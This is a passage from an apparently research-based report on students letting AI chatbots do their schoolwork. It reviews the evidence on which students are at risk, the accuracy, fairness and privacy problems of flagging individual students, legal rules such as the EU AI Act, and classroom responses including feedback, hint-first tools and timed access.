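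AI can do harm without widening the gap between high and low achievers. If high achievers lose more, as Strömberg and colleagues found, the gap in exam scores could shrink while everyone learns less, and a school that tracks only the gap would miss the loss.

### Is there an at-risk type?

Several studies sort students into types. Si and colleagues, for example, divided 353 students into four profiles based on five statements about how they used AI.

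| Main way of using AI | Share of students | Felt dependence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions and translation | 25.2% | 3.64 |
| Long exchanges to refine answers | 37.1% | 3.21 |
| Combining several tools | 22.1% | 3.42 |
| Thinking critically alongside AI | 15.6% | 2.68 |

The last group, which the researchers call "critical co-thinkers", also reported the largest gains in critical thinking. But the students rated their own gains, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have been better thinkers before they used AI.

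The profiles aren't sharply separated. On a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (completely distinct), dividing the students into four groups scored 0.32, and dividing them into two scored 0.44. The clustering method produces as many groups as researchers ask for, whether or not natural types exist. *Profiles of AI Dependency* (2026) also reports four groups, among Filipino students, but its groups reflect how students rated their academic skills and engagement, so the matching number doesn't mean both studies found the same types.

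Si and colleagues also describe a "high depth–high dependence" group of 91 students (25.8% of the sample) who reported both sophisticated AI use and strong dependence. The group includes everyone who scored above the midpoint on both measures. About a quarter of students would fall into such a group even if the two scores were unrelated, so its size isn't evidence of a distinct type of student.

The group included about 47% of the students taking computing and related subjects, compared with 22% of the others, and about 34% of the women, compared with 20% of the men. Computing students may know AI well enough to hand more work over to it, or they may just be more aware of how much they rely on it. Women reported more dependence than men only outside computing subjects. Strömberg and colleagues, who used exam scores, found larger losses among boys, so women may feel more dependent, or be more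 willing to say so, without losing more learning.

The same student changes how she uses AI, which is a stronger objection to fixed types. Most students who did all the assignments in Kontorovich and Wallach's study switched their main type of prompt, and students in Cui's study let AI replace their thinking far more often when they were working for grades than when they were curious. A strength may also protect a student on one task but not on another, as Jiang and Chen found with skill at evaluating AI.

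In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 20% of the time without rewards or feedback and 42% of the time with both. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so the difference must be due to the circumstances rather than personality.

People still differ in how much they rely on AI. In the same experiment, frequent users of the chatbot remained much more affected by its mistakes than people who rarely used it, even with rewards and feedback. Students also described their AI habits very consistently when Chang questioned them twice, a month apart. The subject and the deadline affect whether a student hands work to AI on a given night, but a general tendency can affect how often she does so over a year.

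Personal traits are weak predictors of whether a student will offload a given assignment to AI. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, students who were more confident in working without AI tended to show less dependent offloading, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in confidence account for about 5% of the variation in offloading.

### The evidence by factor

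| Factor | Direction | Strength of evidence | Meaning of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older school and college students | Higher risk than young children | Good: large records over time, though AI use is inferred | Handing over work |
| Younger secondary students | Higher risk | Moderate: one large follow-up | Losing more |
| Low prior knowledge or attainment | Mixed | Moderate: experiments and other comparisons disagree | Losing more |
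| High attainment | Higher risk on ordinary homework | Moderate: one large follow-up | Losing more |
| High attainment | No clear protection | Limited: one experiment | Not noticing |
| Trust in AI | Higher risk | Moderate: differences between people in three experiments, and a one-off survey | Handing over work |
| Enjoyment of thinking | Slightly lower risk | Limited: experiments and surveys give mixed results | Handing over work |
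| Wish to avoid work, or low value placed on learning | Higher risk | Weak: mostly one-off surveys | Handing over work |
| Heavy workload or time pressure | Probably higher risk | Limited: two experiments disagree, and one one-off survey | Handing over work |
| Low confidence in the subject | Higher risk | Moderate: one course followed over time, and surveys | Handing over work |
| Keenness on technology, risk tolerance and computer confidence | Slightly higher risk | Weak: one one-off survey, with some opposing evidence | Handing over work |
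| Gender | Women report more dependence; boys lose more in exams | Weak for dependence (one survey), moderate for losses (one follow-up) | Handing over work; losing more |
| Disability or second language | Unknown | No direct comparison in these studies | All three |
| Low family income without guided tools | Possibly higher risk | Weak: a plausible argument with indirect evidence | All three |

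## Flagging individual students: accuracy, fairness and privacy

A school that knows which factors are associated with risk may want to identify the students who need help. This requires combining the factors into a score for each student, choosing a cut-off, and checking how often students above the cut-off are actually letting AI do their target work.

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for judging one person. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, for example, confidence in working without AI was only weakly related to dependent offloading. If a teacher used a student's confidence to guess their offloading score, the typical error would be less than 3% smaller than if the teacher guessed the average for everyone.

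Combining several factors and observing what students do both help to flag individual students. Researchers have tried both methods for more than twenty years to detect an older way of skipping the work.

### Students who game tutoring software

Some maths programs take pupils through problems step by step and offer a series of hints, the last of which gives the answer. Some pupils click straight through the hints to the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number. Researchers call this "gaming the system".

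*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reported on 70 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 who used such a program for two lessons. Observers watched each pupil about eight times, for 20 seconds each time. Pupils who gamed the program more did worse on a test afterwards (correlation −0.38), even after the researchers adjusted for what the pupils already knew. Chatting and staring into space were not significantly related to scores.

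| Pupils | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, and scored 17% or less beforehand | 24 | 7% | 68% |

The frequent gamers learned less than other pupils who knew just as little at the start, but there were only eight frequent gamers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10).

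All eight frequent gamers had low prior knowledge, scoring 17% or less on the first test. But a teacher who flagged every pupil with a score that low would also flag 24 who never gamed, so only a quarter of her flags would be right. This calculation leaves out nine pupils who gamed occasionally. The label "frequent gamer" was also unreliable, because with eight observations, a single sighting of gaming could put a pupil over the 10% threshold.

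Behaviour is a better guide than prior knowledge to which students are gaming a tutoring program, and the programs already recorded every click. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger (2004), in *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, introduced software that looked for gaming in those records. Baker, Corbett and colleagues then worked on making a detector work for new lessons and new classes in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes how other researchers had an expert explain aloud which behaviour indicated gaming, then turned the answers into 13 patterns. In one pattern, a student searches for the last hint, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong answer.

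*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) lists predicting grades and dropout and directing teachers' attention among the detectors' successes. In the experiment reported in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, the program gave students who gamed the system extra exercises on the material they had skipped, while a cartoon character showed displeasure. Students gamed less, and those who got many extra exercises learned more than gamers usually do.

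Detecting pupils who game the system has been easier than getting them to stop. In *Gaming the System*, Baker recalls that when a teacher told pupils to stop, they would typically start again as soon as she walked away. In *Closing the Loop*, Baker writes that delays between hints seemed to push pupils into new ways of gaming. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* concludes that solutions remain scarce, and that most of those tested try to discourage gaming without improving learning.

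When researchers applied the 13 expert patterns to different programs and groups of students, they also found that gaming varied more with the program than with the group. If a detector flags half a class, the cause may therefore be a bad lesson.

### Detectors that stop working

A detector can also go out of date. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues trained four kinds of model on records from 2005 and tested them on 2021 records from a later version of the same maths program.

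They scored each model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen stretch of gaming a higher score than a randomly chosen stretch of ordinary work. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 records | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | Trained and tested on 2021 records |
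|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Only the decision tree, the simplest of the four models, still worked. The random forest did no better than chance, and XGBoost was wrong more often than right. The program, its hints and its pupils had all changed over 16 years, and Levin and colleagues couldn't tell which change made the other models fail.

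Chatbots change much faster than that, so a school that trains a detector on this year's prompts should assume it will need checking again next year. The school may also miss some AI use, because students can use AI on any phone, whereas tutoring software recorded the pupils who gamed it.

### What current models predict

Several recent models seem to offer schools a way to flag individual students. *Supporting Reflective AI Use in Education* (Marín Díaz, 2025) sorts students into "cognitive risk profiles". *Explainable machine learning for sustainable education* (Tao, Zhang and Ding, 2026) and *Student Dependency on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) both predict how dependent students are on AI. *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students’ Interactions with AI-Generated Content* (Dziubanovska and Maslii) predicts critical thinking from students' habits with AI.

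| Model | Students | What it predicts | What it uses | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marín Díaz | 1,273 undergraduates | Which of three profiles a student belongs to | The six scores that defined the profiles | Accuracy 99.5% |
| Tao and colleagues | Students at several Chinese universities | Level of dependence on AI, from a questionnaire | Other questionnaire answers | F1 0.836 |
| *Student Dependency on Generative AI in Higher Education* | 860 Chinese students | Self-reported dependency score | Other answers in the same survey | R² 0.619 |
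| Dziubanovska and Maslii | 210 Ukrainian students | A high score on a critical thinking test | Three self-reported habits | AUC 0.66 |

None of them predicts whether a student let AI do the target work on an assignment. The scores also measure different things, and the most impressive score is the least informative.

### When a questionnaire predicts itself

Marín Díaz turned each student's questionnaire answers into six scores, such as trust in AI and how often the student checks its output. Software then grouped students with similar scores into three profiles: moderate users, heavy and trusting users, and critical users. A second program predicted each student's profile from the same six scores and got all but 2 of 382 right.

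This is like dividing people into short, medium and tall, and then predicting the group from their height. Success shows that the second program can reproduce the first program's groups. The result would have been much the same if the answers had nothing to do with how students really use AI. The six scores also aren't independent, because one question, about whether students reflect on AI's answers, counts toward three of them.

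There is also some doubt about whether the data came from real students. Marín Díaz describes the profiles as real and told a reviewer that their own students had voluntarily filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. But the article also refers to "realistic behavioral variability" and calls for testing on "real-world datasets", which is odd wording for answers from real students. The data aren't public, so other researchers can't check.

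The two dependence models are also circular, though less so. They predict students' answers to one part of a questionnaire from their answers to other parts, so a habit such as agreeing with everything inflates their accuracy. A school that already has students' answers about dependence doesn't need to predict them. Predicting something outside the questionnaire, such as a test score, would be more useful.

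Dziubanovska and Maslii come closer to that, because their students took an adapted version of the Watson–Glaser test, which asks people to judge inferences and arguments. The AUC of 0.66 means that, given one high scorer and one other student, the model would rank them correctly about two times in three. That is better than chance but far too weak for decisions about individuals. The figure may also be too high, since the paper describes no test on students whose data weren't used to build the model, which is the kind of test Baker considers useful. It also fits oddly with the correlation of 0.586 between checking AI's output and the test score, which would usually produce an AUC nearer 0.8.

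### Reading an F1 score and an R²

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged students who should be flagged. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of students who should be flagged who actually are.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tao and colleagues' F1 score of 0.836 could mean that precision and recall are both about 84%, or that precision is 75% and recall is 94%, in which case a quarter of the flags are wrong. F1 also depends on how common dependence is. If half of all students count as dependent, a rule that flags everybody gets an F1 of 0.67. If one in five does, the same rule gets 0.33. Tao and colleagues divided a continuous dependence score into levels, so the size of each group was partly their choice.

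Pressure to speak in class was the strongest predictor, with 22.9% of the model's explanatory power. That figure measures how much the answer contributed to the model's predictions, not how much dependence speaking pressure causes. A school that used it as a warning sign would be flagging students for being nervous in class, including many who write their own essays.

The model in *Student Dependency on Generative AI in Higher Education* accounted for 61.9% of the variation in students' scores (R² = 0.619), but its typical error was still 4.1 points, compared with about 6.7 for someone who guessed the average every time. The researchers had also removed students with implausible answers, such as those who reported both strict limits on AI in their courses and more than 500 minutes of AI use a day, but a school can't leave such students out. The strongest predictor was what students thought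 their peers did and accepted, so the model could give a student a high score largely because of her friends.

Another approach bases the prediction on what students do in the chat. *Do Students Rely on AI?*, by Zheng, Hao and colleagues, examined 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT during quizzes in 2023. Some features of the students' behaviour strongly predicted whether they adopted ChatGPT's advice. This approach avoids the circularity, but taking good advice can be sensible, and Zheng and colleagues count many such cases as appropriate reliance. Even a model that predicted adoption perfectly couldn't distinguish a student who followed an explanation from one who copied the answer.

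### A worked example with 150 students

Suppose Nadia's year at school has 150 students and 20% of them, or 30, are letting AI do their target work. The school buys a screen with 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of the students who are offloading, and 80% specificity, meaning it clears 80% of those who aren't. These figures are invented, but this accuracy would be respectable for such a screen.

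| | Offloading | Not offloading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 96 | 102 |
| Total | 30 | 120 | 150 |

The screen flags 48 students, but 24 of them aren't offloading. A teacher who heard "80% accurate" would probably expect about ten mistakes among the 48. There are more because four times as many students aren't offloading as are, so a small error rate in the larger group produces as many flags as a high success rate in the smaller one.

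The chance that a flag is right depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of students who are offloading:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With a base rate of 20%, this is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If 10% of the year are offloading, the same screen flags 39 students, 12 of whom (31%) are offloading. At 5%, roughly the share of gaming in Levin and colleagues' records, 17% of flagged students are offloading. The school doesn't know its base rate, which is part of what it wanted to find out. The rate will also differ between a dull worksheet and an essay that students care about.

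The school can make its flags more accurate by giving the 48 flagged students a short unaided check on the same skill and keeping the flag only for those who fail. Suppose that 75% of the students who were offloading fail the check and 87.5% of the others pass. Then 18 of the 24 correctly flagged students fail, along with 3 of the 24 wrongly flagged. Of the 21 students still flagged, 18 were offloading, so the share of correct flags rises from 50% to 86%.

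Adding the check means more students are missed. The screen missed 6 and the check clears another 6, so 12 of the 30 get no help. If a flag leads to a friendly conversation, the school might skip the check and accept more false alarms. But 3 wrong flags out of 21 is too many if each one leads to an accusation.

The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but they may not be. The screen might flag a student who struggles with written English because she has a chatbot tidy her sentences, and she might then fail the check because she misreads the question. If half of the wrongly flagged students failed the check for reasons like this, 30 students would remain flagged after both tests, 12 of them wrongly.

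Repeating the screen makes it more likely that a student who never offloads will be flagged at least once. If specificity is 80% and errors are independent, the chance is 89% over ten assignments.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A screen's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 50 of the 150 students are still learning English, and offloading is as common among them as among the other 100. The screen catches 80% of offloaders in both groups, but it also flags 40% of the honest English learners and 10% of the other honest students.

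The screen still flags 48 students, 24 of them wrongly, but 16 of those 24 are now English learners, who make up a third of the year group.

Whether this counts as unfair depends on the measure. *Balancing Act* (Cheng, Pei and Liu, 2025) uses four measures and treats a gap below 0.20 as acceptable on each.

| Measure | What it compares between the groups | Gap here | Below 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
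| Demographic parity | Share of all students flagged (48% and 24%) | 0.24 | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of offloaders caught (80% and 80%) | 0 | Yes |
| Average odds | Average of the gaps in offloaders caught and honest students flagged | 0.15 | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are right (33% and 67%) | 0.33 | No |

A supplier could truthfully report that this screen passes two fairness tests, even though it flags honest English learners at four times the rate of their honest classmates. A school should ask for the false positive rate in each group, because it measures how often honest students are wrongly flagged.

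Cheng and colleagues tried to predict which of 215 American high school students would do badly in an advanced statistics exam. On the original data, their models found on average 32% to 42% of the at-risk students, depending on the point in the course, and at least half of the flags were wrong. Flagging offloading may be even less accurate, because offloading is much harder to define than exam results.

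The researchers then duplicated records from under-represented racial groups to give the models more examples to learn from. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap between groups in how many students were flagged also widened. Some of the gain in accuracy may not be real if copies of the same student's record ended up in both the training and the test data. Cheng and colleagues point out that removing race from the data doesn't necessarily help, because a model can pick up the same information from related variables.

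Their fairness figures rest on very few students. About 12% of the sample was neither White nor Asian, so the quarter of the data set aside for testing would have held about six such students. A single school may also have too few students to find out whether its own screen is fair.

The school should also check who has accommodations, such as permission to dictate essays, before running any screen.

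### What a label can do

Even a mistaken flag may change how a teacher treats a student. In a 1960s experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Some of the younger ones then gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect, and most find that teachers' expectations matter only modestly. But a teacher who expects a student to cheat may well be suspicious of that student's next good essay.

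Marín Díaz suggests that universities detect "automation-heavy users" early and guide them through mandatory modules on questioning AI, while critical users act as mentors. If the profiles are wrong, some students will take a course they don't need, and everyone will know which group they are in. Marín Díaz told a reviewer that the model isn't designed to predict outcomes for all learners, which is a good reason not to use it to assign compulsory courses.

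A lasting label also conflicts with evidence that students use AI differently from one assignment to the next. A note such as "check whether she can compare sources" is safer than "dependent on AI", because it concerns one piece of work and stops applying once the student shows she can compare them. *Student Dependency on Generative AI in Higher Education* warns against treating a high prediction as a diagnosis, and recommends changes to courses as well as warnings to individual students.

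### Consent and the monitoring of chats

Researchers can study AI use anonymously, but a school has to know who the students are to help them. Marín Díaz collected anonymous answers and considered formal consent unnecessary under Spanish rules. That reasoning no longer applies once a school attaches names to the answers, and students are likely to answer differently.

Valid consent is hard for schools to obtain. Zheng and colleagues analysed only students who had agreed to take part in a study, but a student whose own school asks to read her chats may feel that refusing would make her look guilty. Under European data protection law, consent is valid only if it is freely given, so a school will usually need another legal basis for monitoring.

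Chat logs can also contain private information unrelated to the essay. If a school collects them, it should ask only for conversations about the assignment, tell students beforehand who will read the logs and when it will delete them, and promise not to use them for anything else.

A student also needs to be able to see the evidence and respond to it, which software that explains its predictions doesn't guarantee. Marín Díaz gives such an explanation for one student in the over-reliant group. It cites a very low mental effort score of 0.08, but the table of that student's scores lists 0.80. A student accused on that basis would need to know which score was correct in order to respond.

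### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act allows software that estimates how much students rely on AI, but bans some methods of doing so. Since 2 February 2025, schools and universities may not use AI to infer students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A webcam program that flags students who look bored while they write would normally be illegal.

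The Act classes four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests

A screen for offloading could fall under the second if it affects marks or decides what a student studies next, and under the fourth if the school runs it during exams. It is less clear whether a tool that only prompts a teacher to talk to a student about homework would be covered. Suppliers can sometimes argue that a listed system poses little risk, but not if it profiles individuals, as a tool that scores each student's reliance on AI would.

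Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and document how the system works. Schools that use these systems must put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell students when a system helps make decisions about them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as education, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A school should therefore confirm the date in force before it signs a contract. The ban on inferring emotions already applies.

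## Classroom responses and how well they work

When a teacher finds out that a student let AI do the target work, what to do next depends on why the student did it. Four students might paste the same question into a chatbot. One doesn't know how to begin, one has three essays due tomorrow, one thinks reading the answer taught her the method, and one could do the work but would rather not.

### Matching the response to the cause

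| Why the student used AI | What might help | What probably won't | Whom to offer it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | Teaching the skill again, with a worked example on different material | Taking the chatbot away | Students who do badly on an unaided check |
| Is short of time | A shorter task, time in class or a later deadline | A talk about how learning works | Everyone if deadlines clash, otherwise students who ask |
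| Misjudges her understanding | Predicting her score before an unaided check, then seeing the result | Asking her whether she understood | Everyone |
| Avoids the effort | A reason to care about the task, and marks that depend on unaided work | Easier access to hints | Everyone first, then a private conversation |

No trials seem to have compared matched responses like these with giving everyone the same response, so the table is only a starting point.

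Screening for offloading can't distinguish these four students, because they all sent the same request. A short unaided quiz works better, because the student who was avoiding effort may well pass it, while the one who lacks the knowledge will probably fail. If the teacher asks everyone to predict their score first, a student who expects five out of five and gets two has misjudged her understanding. Asking students directly is the easiest way to find the one who ran out of time.

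Teachers can use most of the responses in the table with the whole class, which avoids many of the problems with flagging individual students. If Nadia's teacher has everyone write a first comparison in class, a student who would have done it honestly at home loses nothing, and nobody is labeled. Individual help makes sense when it takes a lot of time, like reteaching, or should be private, like a conversation about motivation.

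### Showing people how they used AI

Students can also get individual feedback without being flagged. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports the best test of this, an online experiment with 704 British adults in August 2026. Participants practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI.

Some students practised without AI. The rest had a chatbot that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if asked. The researchers randomly added feedback, a points reward, both or neither.

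After every problem, an AI model read what the person had just asked the chatbot and gave feedback in three short notes: how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their own practice, and something to watch for in their understanding of the next problem. The notes never included advice to ask for less help. The reward was 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, 5 if the person had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

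| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The researchers estimated the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that got it with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback lowered the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of getting a test question right by 51%.

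The changes in the averages are smaller than these odds ratios suggest. Combining the groups in the table, people asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of problems with feedback and 16.5% without it, or roughly one problem in nine instead of one in six. They got 65.5% of the test questions right with feedback and 60% without it, a difference of a third of a question. The odds ratios are further from 1 than the averages imply because they estimate the change for a given person. Most people never asked for a full answer anyway, so feedback could do little to change their behavior.

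The evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The 95% interval for asking for answers is 0.22 to 1.00, which just reaches 1, the value that means no effect. The interval for test success is 0.98 to 2.33, which extends slightly past it. The p-values were 0.026 and 0.030, but they come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers registered this choice in advance, so they didn't pick it to suit the results. The more common two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, to just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

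People who got feedback with the AI did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. AI without feedback did no clear harm either, since the gap between 62% and 65% could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that having to ask for the answer was enough to put many people off. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment said they had mainly used AI to get answers.

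Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. With feedback, 38% of people asked for at least one full answer, about the same as the 39% with AI alone. But after asking for one, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. Feedback didn't measurably improve people's ability to predict their test scores, so it may have changed what they did without making them better judges of their own understanding.

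### Why the points may have failed

The reward had no detectable effect on either outcome. The odds ratio was 0.66 for asking for full answers (interval 0.31 to 1.40) and 0.76 for test success (interval 0.50 to 1.18). These intervals are wide enough to include a useful reduction in offloading, so the experiment doesn't rule out that rewards can work.

The reward may have discouraged people from using the chatbot at all, including for explanations that would not have lost them points. People in the reward group asked for help on only 77% as many problems as the AI-only group, but 63% of those problems still ended in a request for the full answer, compared with 51% in the feedback group. The reward also left people feeling that they had worked harder than those given feedback.

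The points had no value outside the experiment. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right rejected the chatbot's mistakes about twice as often as people without the payment or feedback. But the payment was for correct answers and was combined with feedback, so the result can't show what paying people to ask for less help would do.

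### From paid adults to a class of 14-year-olds

No pupils took part in the fractions experiment. Participants were 39 years old on average, had almost certainly met fractions before, and were paid the same however well they did. If a 14-year-old learning something for the first time is told that the chatbot did her working for her, she may not be able to act on it, because she may not know how to do the working herself.

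Students also took the test straight after practice, so the experiment can't show what would happen over a term. They might get used to the feedback and stop reading it, or they might form better habits that last. They could also open a different chatbot on their phones.

A teacher could try a version of this on paper. When students hand in homework, they each write down which part AI did, what they therefore didn't practise, and which part they would find hardest to do alone. This takes two minutes and needs no software. But students have to notice and admit what they handed over to AI, whereas the experiment's software identified it for them, so the paper version may not produce the same result.

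The researchers also recommend giving people useful requests to copy, such as "Here is my attempt. Help me identify where my reasoning goes wrong." Kontorovich and Wallach gave students a list of prompts for one assignment and suggest that this may broaden how students share the work with AI. In 16 conversations in their study, students asked the chatbot to check a substantial share of their own ideas, and only one of these conversations ended with a student copying its answer unchanged. But these students may have understood more to begin with, and so had more ideas to check.

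### Tools that give hints first

AI learning modes such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode ask guiding questions before giving answers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Chounta (2026) concludes that tools built to give hints and prompt reflection produce longer-lasting learning than general chatbots that supply complete answers.

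In the Turkish maths trial, the best-known experiment, students whose AI tutor gave hints avoided the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused, but they did no better than students with a textbook. They also took the exam the same day, so the trial does not support the claim that hints make learning "more durable". In one of the American trials that Walker and colleagues reviewed, hints were less effective than an immediate answer with an explanation.

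Students who are given a hint-first tutor can still get answers from another chatbot. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which students got around such limits when they also had an unrestricted tool. Hint-first tools are therefore most useful in supervised lessons, or for students who want to learn and would like help resisting the urge to ask for the answer.

The same paper cites evidence that withholding answers can also demotivate weaker students and make them depend on the system more. A student who can't follow the first hint won't get much from the second and may conclude that she is bad at maths. A tool could reduce this risk by showing a full worked example of a similar problem after a failed attempt, then prompting her to return to the original.

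### Attempting first and delaying access

Another approach is to leave the chatbot unchanged but control when students can use it. This draws partly on research on "productive failure", which suggests that people learn more from an explanation if they have already struggled with the problem, as long as the struggle doesn't overwhelm them.

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested this with 105 university students in Barcelona. The students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions on each. One group always had access to a chatbot, a second never did, and a third had access only when software unlocked it. The software based this decision on how often a student had failed, how long she had spent on the task, and whether she had used AI on earlier texts. The researchers had trained it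 on simulated students to favour unlocking the chatbot after a student had struggled.

After an unrelated drawing activity, everyone answered new questions alone.

| | AI always available | AI at chosen times | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the unaided test, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers correctly judged right or wrong, out of 8 | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Average requests to the chatbot | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

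Students with timed access scored about one question higher than those with unlimited access (p = 0.014) and judged their own answers more accurately. They did no better than students without AI on either measure.

Rotter and colleagues advise policymakers against both unlimited access to AI and full restriction. Their results support the advice against unlimited access better than the advice against full restriction. Students without AI made more mistakes while working through the texts, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for gender, which was unevenly spread across the groups. The best argument for timed access over none is that students liked it. Several said that help after a few failures kept them from getting frustrated.

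The timed group also used very little AI. About 43% never used it, either because the software never unlocked it or because they chose not to. The experimenters had strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever it was available, so the unlimited group may have relied on it more than they would have at home. The comparison may mostly show that students do better when they work through the texts themselves than when they ask a chatbot about them eleven times.

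Another problem with the design is that everyone in a session got the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions. If one session happened to attract stronger readers, its whole group would look better. The researchers didn't test what students knew about the topic beforehand, so they can't rule this out.

One student noticed that the chatbot appeared after some wrong answers and was "tempted to answer wrong purposely" to unlock it. Pupils found similar ways around the rules of older tutoring programs. Students would have more time to discover such tricks over a school year than in an experiment that took less than an hour.

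A teacher can delay access to a chatbot without software. Nadia's class could put their phones away and spend the first 15 minutes on the two sources. Each student would write three sentences about how the accounts differ and hand in a copy. They could then use a chatbot to criticise what they wrote. This suits students who avoid effort or misjudge their understanding, because they find out what they can do before they get help. It works much less well for a student who has never compared sources, so the teacher might first give that student a completed comparison of two other sources to study.

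Delaying access to the chatbot could also backfire when time is short. Rotter and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which the effect of early versus late access on critical thinking depended on how much time people had. A student who gets the chatbot only five minutes before a deadline will probably ask it for the answer.

### Changing what students hand in

Students can copy a chatbot's reply without thinking if it is exactly what the teacher asked for. Kontorovich and Wallach suggest designing assignments so that the reply differs from the work students hand in. For example, students could discuss a conjecture of their own with the AI and then write a proof of it. In the assignment they studied, the two were the same because the homework was to explain a proof. They offer their suggestion as a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

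This idea is limited because students can ask a chatbot for the second product too. A chatbot that will discuss a conjecture will also prove it. It can also write many of the assignments that teachers hope are "AI-proof", such as a personal reflection or a diary of how the essay developed. Changing the product helps only if the new one depends on something the chatbot doesn't have. For example, Nadia's teacher might ask each student to respond to an objection that a classmate raised in Tuesday's discussion. Nadia could still describe the discussion to a chatbot, but she would have to understand the objection to do that well.

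Short oral explanations are harder to hand over to AI. The teacher might ask, "Which sentence in the diary made you trust the miner less?" A student who weighed the sources can usually answer, even if AI corrected her grammar. Questioning 30 students for three minutes each takes an hour and a half, and few teachers can spare that for every essay. Questioning five students per assignment takes 15 minutes and reaches everyone over six assignments. If the teacher draws names from a hat and doesn't put them back, students have no reason to think they were chosen out of suspicion.

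Speaking is a separate skill, though, and a student who is nervous or still learning English may know much more than she can say in three minutes. She should get the question in advance, be allowed to use notes, or answer in writing under supervision.

In supervised writing, students do the target work where they can't easily hand it to AI, but they don't have to write the whole essay there. In the history lesson, students could compare the sources and plan their argument in class, then write it up at home with AI allowed for vocabulary and grammar. This takes lesson time, and students who use dictation or other approved tools must be able to use them in the room.

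Older research supports both methods, since producing an answer generally helps people remember it better than reading one does. But there seem to be no randomised trials showing that oral explanations or supervised writing reduce substitution at home or raise later unaided scores in classes where students have AI. Some programming courses let students use AI and then interview them about their code. Comparing such a course with the previous year's version can show whether students' behaviour changed, but it can't reliably show whether the interviews caused the change.

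### England's product standards

The UK government expects AI products for schools in England to give hints before answers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026, is mainly for companies that make and supply these products. Under the standards, a learner's tool shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should ask learners for a first step or an explanation of what they already understand, start with hints, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. Pupils had suggested a similar "schools mode", according to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026).

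Products should also detect offloading and report it to teachers. The standards list four signs:

- clicking a button that reveals the full solution
- pasting text into an answer box
- accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer
- choosing an option such as "complete this for me"

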